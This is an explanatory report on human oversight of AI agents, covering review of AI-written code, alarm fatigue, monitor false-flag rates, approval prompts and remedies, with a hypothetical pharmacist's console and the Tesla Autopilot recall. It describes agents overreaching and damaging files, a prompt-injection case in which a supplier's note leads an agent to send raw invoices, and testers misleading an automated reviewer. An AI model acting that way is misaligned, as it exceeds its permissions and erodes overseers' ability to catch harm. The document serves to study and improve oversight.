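In one study of programmers, the main problem was not that people failed to look at the display. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

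Participants corrected 28 of 71 silent defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they had done something beyond running the supplied checks, so they were hardly passive. The trouble was in what they did:

- In 40 cases, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35 of those, they produced evidence that could reveal the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they went on to correct the defect. They corrected two more by other routes.

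One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal it, nor would asking the agent in general terms to check its work. Participants had to think of the refund test themselves, because nothing on the screen suggested it.

Participants' confidence ratings did little to distinguish good reviews from bad ones. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to correct a silent defect. Other measures were more useful. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, and they spent more of the time on resolved defects without typing. The same person also tended to report checking more thoroughly on the task where they caught the defect.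 So a low count of clicks and keystrokes isn't a sign of poor oversight, and may mean the operator is reading.

The time difference doesn't prove that slower review catches more errors, because correcting a defect also takes time. Programming skill mattered too, so a better display can't fully replace knowledge of the work. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

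Dissanayake and colleagues also found signs that an obvious failure briefly makes people more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, a warning about the AI's weak points will help more beside each relevant case than on a welcome screen.

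### When an explanation helps and when it persuades

These studies seem to conflict. Reviewers found errors faster when the display led them to the relevant evidence, and they valued the list of assumptions. But they also accepted wrong answers because the explanation looked sensible. Removing explanations would probably not be a good solution, since participants struggled when they couldn't see how the agent had reached its answer.

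One way to judge an item on a display is to ask how often it would look the same if the AI were wrong. Suppose 10% of an agent's answers are wrong, and a reasonable-looking plan accompanies 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Seeing such a plan should lower an operator's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong only from 10% to 9.5%. Suppose instead that the display compares the agent's claim with an independent record, and the two match for 99% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. A match should lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%.

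The plan is much more pleasant to read than the match, and probably more persuasive, but it gives almost no information about whether the answer is right. In the programming study, the passing checks were no help in finding silent defects, because every correct program and every silently defective one passed them.

The ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display had a similar weakness. They reflected the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. The valve light at Three Mile Island was misleading for the same reason. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. One participant objected that the system seemed "100% confident" whenever it displayed a tick.

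This suggests that the new display may have a sound layout but a poor source of information. A list of requirements with ticks from independent checks could plausibly perform much better, but none of these studies tested that, and independent checks aren't always available. For example, a program can confirm how many items are in a cart more easily than it can confirm that an agent chose the best source for an aquarium's prices.

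Showing an explanation later can also make it less persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. In the radiograph study, people answered before seeing the feedback, which may be why wrong feedback did relatively little harm, though the study also differed from the others in its tasks and participants.

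Forming a view first also takes time, and it works only if the operator can judge the case from the original data. A pharmacist can look at a kidney result and decide on a suitable dose in well under a minute. A programmer can't write a whole program to review one, but could write down one test and its expected result before reading the agent's code. For example, a charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. Writing the test first would address the step where most participants in the programming study went wrong.

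### Choices for the pharmacist's console

The best-supported change is to show what the AI reports separately from what other software has measured. For the console, this means reading each dose back from the patient's record and repairing the "stopped" message as described for D3. When the console loses contact with the records system, it should blank the reading or mark it as out of date. The evidence for this comes from experience in the nuclear industry and simple logic, and there is no obvious good argument against it.

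The console should also make missing information easy for the pharmacist to see. "No kidney result found" needs its own symbol and should come before the requirements that the AI has met. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for something like this, and one ranked the specification highest because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Assumptions that change the dose, such as using a three-week-old blood test, need the same prominence. A long list of harmless assumptions would bury the important ones, so the console should order them by their effect on the patient.

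When the console reports that a proposal has passed an automatic check, it should show what the check covered and what it left out. A message such as "Dose within the normal range, interactions not checked" shows a pharmacist what to check next, which a plain green tick doesn't. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend this approach for coding agents but didn't test it.

The pharmacist should be able to open the full reasoning and logs, but the display should not show them by default. Participants in the first and third trace studies complained about the volume of text, while some in the second wanted more detail than the summaries gave. A short summary with direct links to the kidney result, the current prescription and the relevant guideline is a sensible compromise. The links should lead to the original documents, because a quotation chosen by the AI may leave out something important.

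For a small group of dangerous drugs, the console could show the patient's data first and reveal the AI's proposal only after the pharmacist has entered a dose. The evidence for this approach is weaker and it takes more effort from pharmacists, so the hospital should try it on a few drugs before extending it. Using it for every proposal would add to the load on pharmacists, who can handle only so many prompts in a shift.

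The hospital should test the new console by planting wrong proposals and comparing the share that pharmacists catch with each version. It shouldn't judge the console by whether pharmacists like it, feel confident or open the links often. This takes a larger test than most organisations would expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% of errors caught (the rate in the third trace study) to 75%, the hospital would need about 80 planted errors with each version. It would need more if each pharmacist faced several of them, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The third trace study had 24 planted errors with each display, which is too few to rule out an improvement or a loss large enough to matter.

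## Alarms, approval requests and operator workload

A display can fail even if every message on it is correct. If nearly all the messages turn out to be harmless, operators learn to dismiss the next one too. A well-known example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

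The machine could stop in two ways after detecting a fault. As *The Operator Interface* explains, a "treatment suspend" required a complete reset, while after a "treatment pause" the operator only had to press P for "proceed". Pauses were frequent, up to 40 in a day, and usually meant the patient had received too little radiation. The accompanying messages, such as "Malfunction 54", didn't explain what was wrong.

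On 26 July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment. The console displayed "HTILT", "NO DOSE" and "TREATMENT PAUSE", so the operator pressed P to proceed, which was standard practice. The operator did the same after each further pause until the machine locked, by which time the patient had received a massive overdose.

The "NO DOSE" message was false and could have misled even an operator who had never seen a pause before, so the number of alarms wasn't the only fault. But a long run of harmless pauses helps explain why the operator didn't stop to investigate. The design also made continuing much easier than finding out what was wrong. The manufacturer had made a similar trade-off earlier, when operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long. It let them copy the data by pressing the return key repeatedly,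 and that shortcut played a part in several accidents.

### Alarm limits in the process industries

Refineries and chemical plants have had to deal with this problem for decades. Two documents guide their alarm design: EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Under ISA-18.2, an alarm signals an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. If there is nothing for the operator to do, the message belongs in a log. The usual targets are roughly as follows:

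- In normal running, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes. Two is about the most that an operator can manage for long.
- More than ten alarms in ten minutes is an alarm flood.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, depending on how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator has to act.

Engineers also look for nuisance alarms. A tank level that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm dozens of times an hour, so engineers add a short delay or require the level to fall well below the limit before the alarm can sound again. They suppress alarms from equipment that isn't running and group alarms that share a cause.

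AI deployers would have to apply these practices to their own systems, and the numbers may not hold there. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people took a median of 33 to 39 seconds to judge an agent's request when they could see the full history. At that pace, ten requests in ten minutes would take up more than half of an operator's time.

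An approval request also puts pressure on the operator to approve it. An operator can silence an alarm and carry on, but an agent waiting for approval may do nothing until somebody answers, and saying yes is the quickest way to get it moving again.

### Why most flags are false

Many deployers use a monitor, which is software that checks an agent's actions and flags the suspicious ones for a person. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Over 5,000 actions, it flags on average 4.75 of the 5 harmful ones and 99.9 of the 4,995 harmless ones. The operator sees about 105 flags, of which about 5 are for harmful actions.

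In general, if a proportion b of actions are harmful, and the monitor flags a proportion s of those and f of the others, the share of flags that are real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

which comes to about 4.5% here. When b is small, f matters far more than s, as the table shows. Its last two rows use figures from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a two-stage monitor for the company's coding agent. A fast filter errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check looks again at whatever the filter stopped. The rate of 1 harmful action in 1,000 is still invented.

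| Monitor | Flags in 5,000 actions | Share that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 105 | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 2% | 105 | 4.8% | 0 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.2% | 15 | 32% | 0.25 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (93.4%, 8.5%) | 429 | 1.1% | 0.33 |
| Anthropic's two stages together (83%, 0.4%) | 24 | 17% | 0.85 |

Raising the first monitor's catch rate to 100% would hardly improve it, but cutting its false flags to a tenth would make each flag about seven times as likely to be real. Anthropic's second stage has an effect similar to cutting false flags, but it lets more harmful actions through.

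If the agent takes 5,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, 105 flags come to about 13 an hour, slightly more than a refinery operator can manage for long. An operator who approves every flagged action will be right more than 95% of the time, but will also let through every harmful action the monitor flagged.

### What a high acceptance rate shows

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to the same engineering article. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and concludes that many users are probably clicking by reflex.

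A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users approve requests without reading them. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will accept 99.9%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an automated reviewer that can't get tired, and it approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A high acceptance rate doesn't show that users trust the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they do read when there is something to decide, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

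Planting dangerous requests is a much better way to find out whether people are reading the prompts they approve. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model that screens actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

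There are reasons to doubt the exact numbers. Anthropic published them to support a change to its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, since each tester saw only one planted command. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, part of the fall may not be due to fatigue. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that even large errors in the study wouldn't change the conclusion that many people approve routine prompts without reading them properly.

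*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that requests approval for more actions can be less safe, because reviewers tire. Its evidence comes from modelling, not from a study of people, but Anthropic's figures illustrate the mechanism. If the operator had to approve all 5,000 actions and had a catch rate of 5%, they would catch an average of 0.25 of the 5 harmful ones. If they reviewed only the 105 flagged actions, in sessions short enough to keep the catch rate at 17%, they would catch 0.8 of the 4.75 harmful ones the monitor found. The operator would review far fewer actions but catch about three times as many harmful ones, though more than four of the five would still be missed on average.

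Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that covers almost anything a program can do.

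*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Like other failure reports, these don't show how often such damage occurs.

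People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and highly experienced users in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), so a higher interruption rate is weak evidence that people are catching dangerous actions.

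### The case for keeping frequent prompts

In one experiment, asking users to approve each action separately worked best. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group had to approve or reject every action. Another had an AI model approve some actions and refer the rest to the user. The third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and opening private information.

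| | Approve every action | AI review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules did badly because people rarely used them to decide what the software could do. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that the software referred back to them. People who were asked to approve every action allowed only 40% of the same unrequested actions. Yan doesn't establish why the groups differed, but perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already taken care of safety.

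This is good evidence against assuming that fewer prompts are always safer, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. Eighteen prompts are too few to wear many people down, and when seven of them concern unrequested actions, people have good reason to read carefully. Some approvals also weren't mistakes. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and most were probably happy for it to do so. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

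Another advantage of a prompt is that it holds the action until somebody answers. Even a careless reviewer sometimes catches an error, and when the action is irreversible, a weak check beforehand may be more useful than a good one afterwards. New operators also learn from prompts what an agent tends to do. A tired person may fail less predictably than an automated reviewer, whose weaknesses an attacker can study. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the company's automated reviewer. But attackers can target people as well, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

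Approval prompts are easy to justify when they are few and each concerns something important. They are much harder to justify for a coding agent that interrupts hundreds of times a day, because the operator has usually stopped paying attention before a dangerous request arrives.

### Remedies and their costs

Systems can reduce operators' workload by asking for approval less often. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which they can do little damage. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. A deployer could also require approval only for actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface, which would leave 40 requests out of 5,000. Asking less often requires someone to decide correctly in advance which actions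 are harmless. A sandbox also takes work to set up, and it stops being safe once the agent needs wider network access.

Making each request more informative is a different approach. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Their alternative display quotes the user's original restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It takes this history from a record of what the agent did, and not from the agent's own account. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

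| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, restriction and log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information clearly helped, but it is uncertain whether arranging it around the consequence adds much. After adjustment, there were 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with that arrangement than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Both of the fuller displays also took considerably more effort than the short description. Reading 105 flags at 33 seconds each takes almost an hour, so this remedy works only if the deployer also reduces the number of requests. If people refused 14% of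 safe requests at work, as they did with the last display, they would unnecessarily refuse about 700 of every 5,000 actions by an agent. They would probably become less suspicious if few requests were unsafe, but they might then miss more of the unsafe ones too.

Batching combines many requests into one decision. It reduces interruptions and makes related changes easier to compare, but a single careless click then approves all of them. On the pharmacist's console, 39 routine dose changes in a batch of 40 could make the remaining one look routine too. The hospital could batch low-risk changes and exclude dangerous drugs. Operators can also approve a plan before the agent starts, but the agent may depart from it.

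A second reviewer, whether a person or a program, helps only by catching things the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89% to 89.6%. Having a second person read every request also doubles the labour, and each reviewer may rely on the other to be careful. It makes more sense to reserve a second review for a few critical tasks and to have the second reviewer decide before seeing the first one's answer.

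Planted test cases can keep operators alert as well as measure their performance. Adding 5 wrong actions to the 105 flags would double the number worth refusing, from about 5 to 10, so careful reading would catch one more often. The software has to ensure that a test action never runs, even if an operator approves it. Operators should know that tests happen, because secret tests could damage their trust in the system and in their managers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through oversight work to protect their attention, which requires enough trained staff.

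Automatic screening saves the most labour. With OpenAI's Auto-review, the agent stopped to ask the user about only 3 of the 720 actions that would otherwise have needed approval, and in 4 more cases it continued by a safer route after a refusal. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. But users had chosen their own modes, and a model graded the harm, so the screening may not explain the whole difference.

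Operators never see the dangerous actions that the screening misses. The classifier in Anthropic's earlier test missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly uses auto mode for his own code but switches back to manual review for work that affects other teams.

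For most office and coding agents, it makes sense to screen routine actions automatically and ask the operator to approve only those that are irreversible or affect other people. The operator will then see fewer but harder requests, and will have less practice at judging them.

### Putting an alert problem in the register

An excess of alarms or approval requests can easily go unrecorded in a discrepancy register because there is no single faulty screen to photograph. A deployer needs measurements to describe it. The thresholds below are proposals, and only the first uses a figure from alarm practice.

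| Measure | What would justify an entry | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the busiest ten minutes | More than ten for one operator | Whether the requests were worth making |
| Share of flags that are real | Fewer than 1 in 20 | What the monitor missed |
| Decision time | Most approvals take less time than reading the request | Whether a slow reviewer understood it |
| Acceptance rate | Operators accept far more than a careful second review of the same requests | Anything much on its own |
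| Planted errors missed | Any miss on a critical task, or more misses late in a shift | Performance on errors unlike the planted ones |
| Prompts switched off | A growing share of operators bypass requests | Why they do it |

These measures are most useful together. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists accept 99% of the AI's proposed dose changes, taking a median of four seconds. To check whether they are reading the proposals, the hospital plants 20 wrong doses over a month, and the pharmacists approve 12 of them. The true miss rate could be from about 39% to 78%, but even the lower figure is unacceptable for a task in which a mistake can kill someone. The entry would list the possible error as "approves a harmful dose as routine".

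The entry could also change the rank of other discrepancies. Checking the dates of blood tests was the safeguard that kept D2, the ambiguous green mark, out of the top tier when considered on its own. A pharmacist who spends four seconds on each proposal probably isn't making that check. Without it, D2 would belong in the top tier even after a developer had repaired the date formats.

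## Correcting a discrepancy and checking the correction

An organisation that has ranked a discrepancy still has to choose a repair and check whether it works. Software teams can easily rush both steps, because a developer can release a change and close the entry the same day. Nuclear practice has clear rules for closing an entry, which AI developers and deployers would have to adopt. The recall of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, shows how much can remain uncertain after a company has installed a repair in about two million cars.

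### The order of remedies

Safety engineers generally prefer remedies that don't depend on people noticing or remembering something. From strongest to weakest, they can remove the hazard by design, add a guard that blocks the harmful result, improve the display, add a warning, or train the operators. For D3, the false "stopped" message on the pharmacist's console, the options might look like this:

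| Remedy | What would change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The software checks for a stop command before each change | A change already under way may finish |
| Add a guard | The records system refuses further changes from a batch after Stop | It may also refuse the pharmacist's own corrections |
| Improve the display | The console shows "stopping" and the number of changes left | Those changes still reach patients' records |
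| Warn | A note beside the button says that changes may continue | A pharmacist in a hurry doesn't read it |
| Train | Pharmacists learn to wait after pressing Stop | A new or tired pharmacist doesn't wait |

The "stopping" message makes the display accurate, but the pharmacist still can't stop the remaining wrong doses. The best repair for D3 is probably to check for a stop command before each change and correct the message.

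Suppose, as in the earlier example, that pharmacists press Stop during a batch 20 times a year, with two wrong doses still waiting each time. If training cut the share of those doses that reach patients' records from 90% to 30%, 12 a year would still do so. A check before each change would prevent nearly all of them, whether or not the pharmacist had attended the training.

A warning or retraining alone is weak evidence for closing an entry, because the flaw is still there and the next operator will face the same screen. A training record shows only that people attended, and a test given just after a course probably overstates how well they will do six months later.

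Warnings are still useful as temporary measures. The hospital could put up a notice about the Stop button the same afternoon, while the developer might need weeks to change the batch software. The entry should stay open until that change is made. Training can be the right main remedy when the cause was a lack of skill.

### The NRC's rules for closing an entry

Under the NRC's 2012 manual, a plant that corrects discrepancies should:

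- **Consider related discrepancies together.** One repair shouldn't interfere with another. The plant may begin repairs before it has found every discrepancy, but it has to consider possible interactions first.
- **Retest with the method that found the problem.** If a comparison with guidelines revealed it, the plant repeats that comparison. It can use another method if it has a reason, and after many changes to one part of the interface it may need to validate the final design as a whole.
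- **Check for new discrepancies.** The repair may have introduced one.
- **Record the reason for anything left as it is.** The discrepancy register has a field for this.

The repair for D3 could fail because of D1, in which narrow screens cut off dose units. "Stopping" and "stopped" have the same first five letters, so if a ward laptop cuts off the status message too, a pharmacist could see "stopp" in both cases. The developer should fix the column widths first, or choose messages that start with different characters.

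D3 is harder to retest because the hospital learned of it from a pharmacist's report, which it can't repeat. Waiting for complaints is a poor substitute. If the false message still appeared on one press in ten, there would be a 12% chance of it never appearing in a year with 20 presses. Even if it did appear, someone would have to notice and report it.

A better check is to recreate what the pharmacist did. A tester presses Stop during a running batch and compares the display with the patients' records, then repeats the log search that found seven orders that changed after a stop command. These checks cover the software, but someone should also watch pharmacists use the new screen, because the danger in D3 came from what a pharmacist would do after reading "stopped".

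The repair could create new problems. If the console loses its connection, "stopping" may stay on the screen indefinitely, and the pharmacist won't know whether to wait. A batch that halts halfway also leaves some patients with new doses and others with old ones, so she needs a list of which changes went through, which she didn't need when every batch ran to the end.

If the hospital fixes the mismatched dates (D4) but postpones fixing the ambiguous green mark (D2), it has to record why D2 is tolerable. "Pharmacists check the date of the blood test" would be a poor reason if most approvals take four seconds, because that leaves little time to check.

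### How many clean trials are enough

If n independent trials all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This rule of three follows from the earlier formula for small tests. If p is the failure rate, setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 60 successful presses of Stop, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. At 20 presses a year, that would mean one false message a year on average. An automated test could press the button 3,000 times overnight. If every press succeeded, the limit would fall to 0.1%, or about one false message in 50 years.

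A single failure raises the total number of trials needed to support the same 5% limit to 93. If the developer then repairs the fault, the count should start again from zero, because the earlier trials tested different software.

The trials also have to be independent. Sixty presses on the same batch and computer are closer to one trial repeated 60 times. A useful test would vary the batch size, when someone presses Stop, the network speed and the screen width. Even then, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test.

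Trials with people are much harder to run, since 60 independent trials may require 60 pharmacists. A hospital can therefore get strong evidence that the software halts the batch, but will usually have much weaker evidence that pharmacists heed a warning. This is another reason to prefer remedies that don't rely on the operator.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which helps keep the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 NHTSA expanded this into an investigation called EA22002. One aim, according to NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary*, was to explore whether Autopilot undermined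 drivers' supervision.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA excluded 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, or the crash was unrelated to a fully engaged Autopilot. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of these were fatal.

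NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it for at least five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had still met Autopilot's criteria for staying engaged, so those criteria were a poor measure of attention.

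Another 111 crashes apparently involved mode confusion. The driver turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, perhaps without realising it, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of those happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, whereas other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed lane keeping.

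A review of crashes can't show how often drivers stopped paying attention, because it leaves out the trips that ended safely. But so many drivers made similar errors that the design probably contributed, and the comparison with other manufacturers strengthens that conclusion.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible for the car at all times and describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It says it issued the recall voluntarily, in "the interest of resolving EA22-002".

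Tesla also argued that drivers are far safer when they can choose to use Autopilot. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* quotes a statement that there was one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot technology in late 2022, and one per 1.4 million miles without it. This comparison is weak because Tesla designed Autosteer mainly for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway. According to NHTSA, Tesla also receives data mostly on crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Even if Autopilot reduces crashes overall, its warnings could still fail to keep drivers attentive.

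The recall installed new software over the air. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers cancel Autosteer without noticing | An optional setting that also cancels cruise control, so the car slows more noticeably | Off by default on cars already on the road, and drivers can reverse it |
| Autopilot works off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls | Autopilot still works there |
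| Drivers disengage as soon as they switch it on | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity |
| Drivers stop paying attention | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements | It takes effect only after repeated lapses |
| Alerts are small and low on the screen | Larger text, placed higher | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Most of these changes are warnings or closer monitoring. Drivers had to switch on the strongest remedy for mode confusion themselves. Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, but this would have removed the choice that Tesla considers good for safety.

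In April 2024 NHTSA closed EA22002 because of the recall and opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the remedy worked. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars with the new software, in the same categories as before: nine frontal crashes, six losses of traction and five cases of cancelled Autosteer. In a preliminary test with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) adds that Tesla had issued other updates for apparently related problems, and that NHTSA would use the query to consider why these weren't part of the recall.

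Twenty crashes don't prove that the remedy failed, because no remedy would prevent every crash and the mileage was missing. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage for vehicles with and without the remedy. It also asked how Tesla had validated the changes, including any evaluations with human participants, and whether it had predicted how many crashes they would prevent. A company could usefully answer the questions about validation and prediction before it releases a repair.

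The outcome remains unclear. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, as remedied by late January 2026. This figure measures installation, so it doesn't show whether drivers now pay more attention or whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion in the query.

### Problems that lie in the work itself

An interface repair can also fail because the problem lies outside the interface. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each week the tutors reviewed at least five conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

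In a workshop after six weeks, the tutors discussed their experience, and the researchers introduced six changes in week 9. A second workshop took place after week 12.

| Change | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | One of the two most valued changes, because it let them focus on more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | The other most valued change, which gave them a sense of community |
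| An inbox with comments on their feedback | Useful, but one wanted comments more often and in real time |
| A revision of the AI's instructions based on their feedback | Welcome, but they wanted continuing improvements |
| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Little discussed, and one tutor used it to send feedback meant for the AI |

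Reviewing conversations remained repetitive, and tutors still couldn't tell whether their feedback made a difference. The course had used the feedback only once to change the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality first. Nobody had yet decided exactly how the assistant should behave, so tutors gave contradictory feedback and asked for a common standard.

Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can help reviewers see and discuss their disagreements, but someone responsible for the system has to set the standard. This is convincing, because an interface can't display a standard that nobody has set. The hospital would face the same problem if its pharmacists disagreed about when poor kidney function calls for a lower dose. It should assign the register entry for that disagreement to the chief pharmacist, since the console's developer can't resolve it.

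The study is small, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. They received all six changes at once, and there was no comparison group. The researchers studied how the tutors experienced the work but not how many of the AI's errors they caught.

It isn't enough to ask people whether they like a repair. Tutors praised the sharing page in the workshop, but in the questionnaires seven of the eight rated the task as the same or worse at connecting them with other people. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made tutors more aware of what was missing.

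### Who may accept the remaining risk

Some discrepancies will remain, and somebody has to accept the risk. That person should have the authority to pay for a repair or stop using the system, and should be accountable for any harm. At the hospital, the chief pharmacist might be the right person for most entries, and a more senior manager for those in the top tier. The console's developer isn't accountable for the hospital's patients, and a pharmacist on a busy shift usually can't refuse to use the console.

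Tesla's optional setting in effect left this decision to each driver. A driver who leaves it off accepts a risk of mode confusion on behalf of passengers and other road users, who have no say. Developers of AI agents create a similar problem when they make a safeguard optional and the user's mistakes can harm other people.

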